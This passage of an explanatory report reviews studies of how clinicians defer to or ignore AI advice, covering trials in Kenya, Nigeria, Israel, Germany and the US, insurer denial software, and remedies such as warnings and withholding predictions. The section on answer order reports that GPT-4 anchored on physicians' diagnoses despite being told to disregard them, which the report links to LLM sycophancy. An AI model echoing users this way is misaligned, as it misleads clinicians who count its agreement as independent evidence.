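| Küper, images of skin lesions | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 82 of 569 (14%) |

Both groups of physicians worked in the same specialty, so medical expertise alone cannot explain the difference. One group answered written questions with help from an LLM that cited its sources. The other judged images, which they do routinely at work, and saw only a rating on a scale. Physicians may be more willing to give up a fact they only half remember than a visual judgement they make every day, and cited passages give them a reason to change their answer. The difference in scoring probably also widens the gap.

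The type of signal may also explain why the "AI" label mattered in the Danish study but not in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. The advice in that experiment described findings the doctors could look for on the image. The Danish physicians saw only a "positive" or "negative" result that nothing in the vignette could confirm, so they had to rely on their opinion of the source. The Danish study also compared an unfamiliar AI tool with a test the physicians used regularly, while Gaube and colleagues compared AI advice with advice from a colleague the participants had never met.

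Whether physicians answer before seeing the AI's output probably matters less than it might seem. The mammogram readers, who deferred heavily, saw the software's grade before giving their own, while the Danish physicians and the dermatologists answered first. But many of the radiologists in the X-ray experiment saw the AI's prediction together with the image and still gave it too little weight.

Expertise usually makes people harder to sway. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research on skin images in which non-experts tended to defer to the AI, while clinicians were more resistant to its mistakes. But the same resistance lowers accuracy when the AI is right and the clinician is wrong, which happened in about a quarter of the dermatologists' cases.

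The same people can both over-rely and under-rely on AI. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted many wrong recommendations but also rejected some correct ones. Urging them to trust the AI less would probably have led them to reject more recommendations of both kinds. To reduce both errors, they would have needed a better way to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

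## Evidence from clinics and insurers already using AI

A working clinic has no list of which AI advice was wrong, unlike an experiment in which researchers planted the errors. Hospital software can record how often clinicians open a tool, take its advice or dismiss its alerts, but judging whether they were right requires other evidence, such as a later diagnosis, a laboratory test or a second doctor's examination. Many field studies have only the software records.

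### Mammograms and heart traces

In the late 1990s, US clinics began using computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places on a mammogram. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared screening with and without the software at 43 centres. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a woman with cancer receives a more suspicious reading than a woman without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Roy and colleagues give the study's AUC as 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

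At the centres that adopted the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain that rise. Radiologists apparently acted on many of the software's marks that they should have dismissed. However, the centres chose whether to buy the software, so other changes there may have contributed.

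Wrong prompts could also lead to omission errors. In a study by Alberdi and colleagues, British readers given incorrect prompts missed cancers that they had read correctly unaided. Povyakalo and colleagues also studied British readers, and found that the software helped the weakest readers and hurt the strongest. Both studies took place under test conditions, where researchers could follow each reader. Fenton compared whole centres, and so could not separate the readers the software helped from those it hurt.

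The electrocardiogram study cited in *Black Box Warning* involved real patients. Clinicians caught three in four of the mistaken readings of atrial fibrillation, but about two in five of those they accepted led to unnecessary drug treatment. Some of the accepted mistakes might have happened anyway, because doctors also misread electrocardiograms without a printed interpretation.

Modern screening software has produced better results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women in Germany. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they did not recall more women for further tests. Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups.

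The German software also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist judged an image normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The alert appeared 3,959 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times (27%). Those acceptances led to 204 cancer diagnoses, so about one in five was clearly right. The 2,882 rejections are much harder to judge, because a woman may have no further tests after a radiologist rejects her alert. If 1% of those women had cancer, the radiologists missed about 29 cancers and were filtering the alerts well. If 10% did, they missed about 288, more than the alerts helped them find. Some of these cancers would be found only when a woman fell ill or attended her next screening.

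### AI Consult in Kenya

The most detailed field evidence on LLMs comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training but is not a doctor. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends visit notes to an OpenAI model and returns its comments.

In the first version, the officer had to press a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined the logs of 258,106 visits over eight months. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in that time. Officers rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. In interviews, they described using the tool mainly for unclear cases and skipping it when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident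 clinicians are liable to underuse a tool that gives advice only on request.

Some of the advice was less sound than the ratings suggest. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the officer's final notes. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, so they often ignored the tool but still let through most of its harmful advice. The tool may not have introduced all 67 mistakes, since some of its recommendations may have matched what the officer had already planned.

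Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 random visits and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could score. If 7.8% of visits produced harmful advice, as the physicians' panel found, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably applied different standards of harm. A clinic's estimate of how often its staff wrongly follow AI can depend heavily on who reviews the visits.

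Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it ran automatically. A green tick meant no concern, a yellow bell offered optional advice, and a red alert opened a window that the officer had to acknowledge before continuing, though she could leave her decision unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. Penda had divided the clinicians at random within each clinic. For those without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without displaying them.

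The main measure of behaviour was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last response in at least one category was still a red alert. At first this was 35–40% both for officers with the tool and for those without it, so showing the alerts had almost no effect. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, judged them generally sound, and began coaching the officers and telling each one how her rate compared with her colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

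To find out whether the officers should have heeded the alerts, the researchers had physicians who did not know about the tool grade a sample of visits from the notes alone. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the tool's final response for that part of the visit.

| Final response | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in choice of tests |
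|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Red alerts about diagnosis and treatment were a useful warning, but for the choice of tests, the colour did not indicate whether the officer had made an error. The green tick was weak reassurance, since the physicians judged that a third of the treatment plans marked green contained an error. An officer who stopped checking when she saw green would make many omission errors, and the left-in-red rate would not include them.

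After the coaching began, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Treatment errors occurred in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. In the first month, before the coaching, officers with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that chance could explain. So the officers' notes, at least, were better when they followed the alerts more often.

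It is less certain that the care improved as much. Officers could clear a red alert by treating the patient differently or by writing a fuller note, and the graders saw only the note. Two physicians who graded the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Sound advice that officers did not follow

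*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed within days. It reports a randomised trial of the same tool, designed mainly to measure patients' outcomes, that ran from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range extended from 45% lower to 8% higher.

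An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and how the officers responded to them. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

Most of the unjustified decisions must have involved under-reliance. Even if the panel objected to all 195 cases of full compliance, at least 521 of its 716 objections concerned officers who had followed the advice only partly or not at all. Unlike the coached rollout, the trial offered no extra incentives for using the tool. The review started from red alerts, so it could not include errors the tool had missed.

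The officers' notes improved again. Reviewers who assessed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But antibiotic use in patients with fever, the diagnosis of high blood pressure and the referral of malnourished children did not differ detectably between the groups. Either the better notes did not lead to better care, or the improvement in care was too small or too slow to appear within 14 days. The trial could not rule out a benefit of up to 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

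An average can also hide a rare but important success. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician called Njeri caught a child's heart condition with the tool's help, and that a specialist later confirmed it. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. If the child had gone home and felt no worse for two weeks, the visit would have counted as a success in the trial.

### A second examination of the same patients in Nigeria

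Reviewers who read only the notes cannot know what the clinician failed to ask or write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading an LLM's comments. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, and later graded both versions of the worker's plan without being told which was which.

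The LLM recommended 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have had no clear effect. The workers followed 34% of the recommendations. The table divides the recommendations by type, with shares calculated from the published averages.

| Type of recommendation | Followed when it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
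|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Notes on history and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the workers were barely more likely to follow good recommendations than bad ones. They did better with prescriptions and advice to patients, rejecting a larger share of the bad recommendations. They showed almost no ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones for laboratory tests, perhaps because an extra test seems harmless. Another LLM sorted the recommendations and labeled each one as followed or not, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off.

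The workers' selection may even have been worse than accepting every recommendation. Accepting everything would have given each plan an average of 0.66 more helpful changes than unhelpful ones, compared with 0.30 from the workers' own choices. For laboratory tests, accepting everything would have done more damage than the workers' choices did, because most of the recommended changes were unhelpful. This count treats trivial and dangerous changes as equal and assumes the physician's plan is correct.

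Misapplying a recommendation can be worse than ignoring it. In one case, the LLM advised a worker to confirm a positive malaria test before giving treatment. The worker instead removed the test and kept the drug. The patient's test was positive, so the treatment would have been right by luck.

The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's help made almost no difference to that figure. The revised plans omitted slightly fewer medicines but included more tests that the physicians considered useless. The workers, however, reported that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they reported an error by it in only 0.5%. They had to write an explanation for each error they reported, which may have discouraged reporting.

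Doctors who read the notes afterwards also rated the LLM's help more favourably than those who had met the patient. For 59 selected patients, academic physicians judged from the notes that the LLM's help had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians put the reduction for the same patients at about 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academics had more training and may have been better judges of long-term risks such as high blood pressure, which accounted for much of the disagreement. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that care improved as much as the Kenyan notes did.

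The Nigerian workers knew that a physician would treat every patient, and in 77% of cases they would normally have referred the patient to one. They may have weighed the LLM's advice less carefully than if treatment had depended on it. The study involved real patients, but the workers' decisions had no consequences for them, so it falls between an experiment and a field trial.

### Use over a shift

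Clinicians in a 2026 emergency department trial stopped opening an AI system as their shifts went on, although tiredness might be expected to make them rely on it more. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The system, Shaked, used several LLMs to advise on patients' care. For four weeks, one emergency unit had access to it while a parallel unit did not, and the two units treated 1,138 patients in total.

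Doctors' use of Shaked fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within a shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour. A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a chance of about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue, but crowding later in the shift or the growing number of patients the doctor had already assessed could also cause it.

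This result is compatible with the warning that people catch fewer machine errors at the end of a shift. A tired doctor trying to save effort may accept advice already on her screen but skip advice she has to fetch. Tiredness could therefore cause over-reliance on one system and under-reliance on another. Penda replaced its button with automatic alerts, so officers no longer had to fetch advice, but many still disregarded the alerts until the coaching began.

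Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs from Shaked as clinically appropriate, so doctors who didn't open it were usually passing up sound advice. Their decisions weren't necessarily worse, because a doctor who already knows what to do doesn't need the advice. The odds of consulting Shaked were about three times as high when doctors needed a radiology consultation, which suggests that they saved it for cases where they expected it to help. The summary gives no figures on how often doctors who opened Shaked followed its advice.

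Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with Shaked, a difference that chance could explain. Three months earlier, *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), a press report reposted by Technion UK, had included much larger claims from the developers at a hospital in Haifa. They said Shaked shortened admission by an hour and waits for specialists by 25 minutes. The trial's figures deserve more weight because they compare two units over the same four weeks, although the trial and the developers did not measure time in exactly the same way.

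### Message drafts in daily use

Stanford tested AI-drafted replies to patients over five weeks in the summer of 2023. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia et al., 2024) found that 162 clinicians used the drafts for an average of 20% of replies. They spent no less time on messages, but reported feeling less burdened by them.

The 20% figure measures how often clinicians used the drafts, not how carefully they read the ones they used. They may have used only the good drafts, or used drafts mainly for simple messages or when they were in a hurry. In the simulation described earlier, where physicians missed most of the planted errors, researchers knew which drafts were faulty. To measure deference at Stanford, someone would have had to check the replies clinicians sent against the patients' messages and records.

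Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a much larger analysis, published in July 2026, of 146,000 portal conversations involving 10,105 patients. The researchers compared AI drafts with replies clinicians had written, to estimate how much editing the drafts would need. Many drafts were too long, left out a follow-up question or included irrelevant details. For example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

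This analysis measures the burden of editing, not deference to the AI, and physicians who defer more may edit less. If a physician had sent the nausea draft unchanged, a hospital that tracked only edits would have counted the draft as a success. The researchers reduced the editing needed by 26% by training the models on physicians' preferences. Whether that makes patients safer depends on which edits disappeared, since physicians may correct fewer errors when drafts are more convincing, as well as when drafts are better.

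The researchers have not yet measured how long physicians spend editing drafts. One of them, the family physician Tim Burdick, guesses that drafts will save substantial time only when physicians need to change less than 30% of the text. A physician who has to rewrite three quarters of a draft might do better to start from scratch, and one who is short of time has a reason to rewrite less than she should.

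### Doctors who sign insurers' denials

US health insurers also have doctors review software output. These doctors decide whether the insurer will pay for a treatment, usually without meeting the patient. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software picked out claims in which the treatment was not on the approved list for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches.

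At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors evidently did not check most claims individually. But speed alone doesn't prove that they were wrong to defer. If the list was medically sound and the software applied it correctly, opening each file might have changed few decisions. Cigna described the system as simple sorting technology that did not use AI, and said it helped pay doctors faster for routine claims.

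A doctor who signs a batch of denials without checking them may be following her employer's procedure, whatever she thinks of the software, and that would not be automation bias. Telling her to be more sceptical would do little if she had neither the time nor the permission to open the files. Independent doctors would have to review a random sample of the denials, with the full records, to find out how many were wrong.

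A second dispute concerns naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth that manages care after a hospital stay. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff under such a target have to agree with the software to do well at work, so their agreement is a poor measure of what they believe.

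Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. UnitedHealth says the software is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the denials were wrong.

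The appeal figures also can't be used to work out how many denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 5,000 denials, 10 patients appeal and 9 of them win. At least 9 denials were wrong, but the true total could be anywhere from 9 to 4,999. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% success rate would overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. But illness, age and confusing paperwork also stop people with good cases from appealing, so a low number of appeals isn't evidence that the denials were right.

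An insurer's doctor has different incentives from a treating doctor. A treating doctor who accepts a falsely reassuring AI output may see the patient return sicker, and may face a lawsuit. An insurer's doctor is unlikely to hear what happened after a denial, and her employer saves money when she agrees with it. The insurer has a strong reason, however, to look for treatments it approved by mistake. It may therefore check its software's recommendations to approve treatment more closely than its recommendations to deny it.

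Treating doctors have financial incentives as well. In a system that pays for each procedure, a false alarm can bring in revenue, and a doctor who fears being sued may prefer an unnecessary scan to a missed cancer. But the doctor's patient is in the room and can object, describe a symptom missing from the software's data, or ask for a second opinion. A patient whose claim an insurer denies may not know that software was involved.

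### What logs leave out

Penda's left-in-red rate shows how ambiguous a log can be. As Korom and colleagues note, an officer might leave an alert in red because she never saw it, saw it but didn't read it, or read it and disagreed. The first problem calls for a technical repair, and the second for a better design or a lighter workload. If she disagreed and was right, she may have done exactly what a hospital wants from a reviewer.

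Apparent compliance is also hard to interpret, because some of it would have happened without the tool. Once the coaching had taken effect, 80% of visits by officers with the tool ended without a red alert. Someone who saw only those visits might conclude that officers usually followed the software's advice. But about 60% of visits in shadow mode, when officers saw no alerts, also ended without a red one, so the tool and the coaching together accounted for only about 20 percentage points. Most hospitals have no such comparison because they give a new tool to everyone at once.

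Another problem with ratings and error reports is that clinicians choose when to submit them. A clinician who accepts wrong advice usually believes it is right, so she has no reason to rate it badly. Users are therefore least likely to report the errors that matter most for automation bias. This may help explain how a tool could receive 99.5% approval while physicians who reviewed the records found harmful advice in 7.8% of visits.

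Field records can show things that short experiments cannot, such as use of the software falling by more than half over four weeks, or a group of clinicians ignoring alerts until their managers intervene. They also reflect the effects of an employer's targets and a full waiting room. Only records over months or years could reveal a loss of skill, such as the one researchers have reported in colonoscopy. Field records also contain errors the software actually made, at the rate they occur in practice.

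Experiments have the advantage that researchers know the right answer in every case, including cases where the clinician saw no reason to look further. Researchers can also give wrong advice at random to isolate its effect, which would be unethical with doctors treating real patients.

A hospital can get some of both advantages by running the software in shadow mode for some clinicians and having independent doctors examine a random sample of patients. But the sample must be large. If the software is 98% accurate, the hospital must establish the right answer for about 5,000 patients to find 100 errors. A researcher can observe 100 responses to wrong advice by showing 25 clinicians four planted errors each.

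## Trials of ways to reduce deference to wrong advice

Researchers can also plant errors to test whether a change in the software or workflow helps clinicians catch mistakes. Two popular remedies have had disappointing results so far. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when the advice was wrong, and explanations of a biased model's predictions made little difference to clinicians' accuracy. Other trials have tested showing warnings, withholding predictions, changing the order of work and assigning responsibility in new ways.

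Under the break-even rule for overrides, a remedy that only makes clinicians more sceptical may not help, because they will also reject more correct advice.

### Warnings beside each recommendation

Qazi and colleagues followed their trial of AI-trained physicians with *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed the patients in six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. The rating averaged the confidence scores that three LLMs from different companies gave the recommendation.

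The benchmark figure reminds physicians that the model makes mistakes, and the light shows them which recommendations are doubtful. If people skip checks to save effort, the light should help, because physicians can then concentrate on those few.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, it was about 15 points on each. That would be roughly half the loss that wrong advice seems to have caused in the earlier trial, though the comparison is loose because the two trials used different models. The confidence interval also includes a very small benefit. Because physicians saw both cues or neither, it's impossible to tell from this trial whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

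According to the trial's registry entry, the light would be red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. For example, if the benchmark accuracy was 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 82% would average 89% and produce a red light, while three ratings of 99% would produce an orange one. The strict rule for green limits false reassurance, but physicians may learn to ignore orange if most sound advice comes with an orange light.

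A physician using this tool relies on one machine judgement to tell her when to doubt another. One of the three planned raters was GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. Researchers planted the errors in that advice, which probably made this arrangement look better than it would in a clinic. GPT-5.1 had no special tendency to make the planted errors, so it may have recognised them easily. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes. The other two models might share some of its misconceptions, because developers train LLMs on much of the same text.

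The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show what happens when the light is wrong. Suppose physicians catch 40% of wrong recommendations without the light, and that with it they catch 60% of those marked red but only 20% of the others, because the absence of red reassures them. If the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations, physicians catch 52% overall. If it turns red for half of them, physicians catch 40%, the same as without the light, and if it turns red for fewer than half, they catch less than 40%. Evidence from Kenya suggests that this risk is serious, since physicians there found errors in about a third of the treatment plans that AI Consult had marked green.

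False warnings would also be more common in a clinic than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. When only 10% are wrong, 47% are justified, and physicians have more reason to ignore them. A hospital could measure both problems before adopting such a tool by running a simulation in which some lights are deliberately wrong.

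### Withholding doubtful predictions

Software can also hide a prediction that is likely to be wrong, so that the clinician can't defer to it. AI researchers call this selective prediction. Developers have mostly evaluated it in simulations, which assume that when the software hides a prediction, clinicians decide just as they would have without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat the patient for each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. Clinicians read the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored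 the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100.

Three of those six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had identified as harmful. One group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each harmful prediction. They first had to confirm that they understood this to mean that the AI might or might not consider the condition present, and that they should make their own assessment.

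The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was harmful. The rates come from separate statistical models, so they don't combine exactly.

| Measure | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given when needed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

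Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, about 11 more went without it than when clinicians had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one. If so, withholding predictions could leave patients worse off than having no AI at all.

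The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues tested each group's results against the cases without AI but did not test the two groups against each other, so the 5-point advantage of withholding predictions over showing them may be due to chance. Everyone also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones.

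Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. If the screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, a clinician could easily assume that the software checked for pneumonia and didn't find it. The heart failure score also brings that diagnosis to mind, and once it seems to explain the patient's breathlessness, the clinician has less reason to look for a second cause.

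A withheld prediction can be a reason to suspect disease more strongly. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have pneumonia. The software confidently and correctly flags 20 of them and clears 60 of the 70 who don't have it. It withholds its prediction for the other 20 patients. Ten of those 20 have pneumonia, so a clinician who sees no score should raise her estimate from 30% to 50%.

Better instructions might help, but the clinicians had already confirmed what the message meant. They also had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient, so they could not forget about pneumonia. Practice with decision-support tools may help more. Among clinicians who had used such tools at work, missed treatments rose 2 points above their rate without AI, compared with 13 points among those who had not. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was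 too small to compare the groups reliably.

Choosing which predictions to withhold would be harder in a real hospital. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to choose them, and deliberately included some correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld. A hospital's software would have to rely on something like its own confidence in each prediction, so it would show some wrong predictions made with high confidence and withhold more correct ones than the study did.

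The result also bears on the proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to let AI decide the clear cases and have radiologists read most of the others without its help. Their calculation assumes that radiologists would read those cases as well as they do without AI, but a radiologist who knows that the software was unsure about a scan might read it differently. This may matter less if the software withholds everything about a case. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. Withholding it did reduce the harm from wrong output.

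### Who answers first

If people anchor on the first answer they see, clinicians should do better by forming their own view before looking at the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy US physicians worked through up to six diagnostic vignettes in an hour with a version of GPT-4 the researchers had instructed to collaborate. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then entered their answers into the system and could revise them. The AI also compared the two analyses, listing where they agreed and disagreed and criticising each diagnosis.

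Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they consulted it after making their own assessment, and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

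This is weak evidence against having physicians answer first, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI was better than the physicians. Under those conditions, a workflow that increases deference will also tend to raise scores. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first may have reasoned better or simply copied more. A trial would have to include wrong advice to show which order protects patients from it.

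Experiments that did include wrong advice suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice gives only partial protection. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues and by Küper all answered first, but still gave up some correct answers when the AI was wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, after physicians consulted the AI, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8% of cases. Eleven of those 12 drops were minor, at one point out of four.

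Having physicians answer first also created a new problem, because the AI anchored on their answers. In a comparison of diagnosis lists from 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answer, but in only 3% when it had worked first. The AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answer. LLMs tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), and training them on people's ratings of their replies can reinforce this tendency.

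A physician who sees that the AI's answer matches hers may count the same evidence twice, as the Danish doctors did with the dipstick. Developers can avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives her answer and hiding the result until she has committed to a diagnosis.

The main drawback of having the AI go second is the extra time. Physicians took an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the average with the AI second rose to 723 seconds, and the difference became statistically significant. An extra minute and a half per case would be hard to fit into a clinic that sees a patient every ten minutes.

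### Who is responsible

If clinicians check less because they share responsibility with a machine, telling them who is accountable should change how carefully they check. Liu and Wu tested this with physicians in China in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from questions in the national licensing examination, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could change their own.

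Before starting, physicians in three of the four groups read a statement dividing responsibility between clinicians and the AI's developers. One group had full responsibility, and another shared it equally with the developers. The third had "dynamic" responsibility, with reminders of accountability appearing when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group read no statement. The table shows the results for the 96 physicians who passed the attention checks, 24 in each group. The last column is on a scale from 0 to 1, where a lower number means that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better.

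| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference, perhaps because physicians already assume they will be blamed for a wrong diagnosis. This result counts against the theory that making one named person accountable improves checking. Equal responsibility appeared to lower accuracy by about 10 points, but this could be due to chance. The dynamic group did 12.5 points better than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

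It is unclear why the dynamic reminders worked. Physicians in both the equal and the dynamic groups agreed with the AI more and changed their answers more often than those in the control group. Yet the equal group was less accurate than the control group, while the dynamic group was more accurate. The reminders may have helped physicians tell good advice from bad. They may also have reduced under-reliance, if GPT-5.2 was usually right and the control group ignored much of its advice. Liu and Wu did not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the trial can't distinguish these explanations.

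The benefit may also have little to do with responsibility. A reminder that appears during a disagreement makes the physician stop and look again, and a message such as "Compare the evidence for both diagnoses" might work equally well. Liu and Wu did not measure whether physicians felt more responsible. They publicly registered the trial only after running it, though they had recorded their plan elsewhere beforehand. Each group had only 24 physicians, so someone needs to repeat the experiment before hospitals rely on its result.

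Such reminders can work only if the physician has an answer that the AI can disagree with. A radiologist who sees the software's grade before forming her own view may never disagree with it. A reminder also would not appear when the physician and the AI are wrong in the same way. Liu and Wu also warn that reminders may lose their effect as people get used to them, which a ten-case experiment could not detect.

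### The legal risk of overruling AI

Physicians also have to consider what a jury would think. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on research by Bernstein and colleagues, first published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed lung cancer, and decided whether each radiologist was liable. The researchers varied what participants learned about an AI system.

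In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed. In the cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

These results give radiologists a reason to agree with the AI whatever it shows. In the screening example from the first section, software flagged 108 women, of whom 9 had cancer. A radiologist who dismisses the other 99 flags prevents a lot of unnecessary testing but gains no legal protection. If she dismisses one of the 9, a jury may judge her more harshly than if she had not used AI. The legally safest course for her is to recall all 108 women. Bernstein calls this kind of caution defensive medicine and warns that it raises costs and makes patients anxious.

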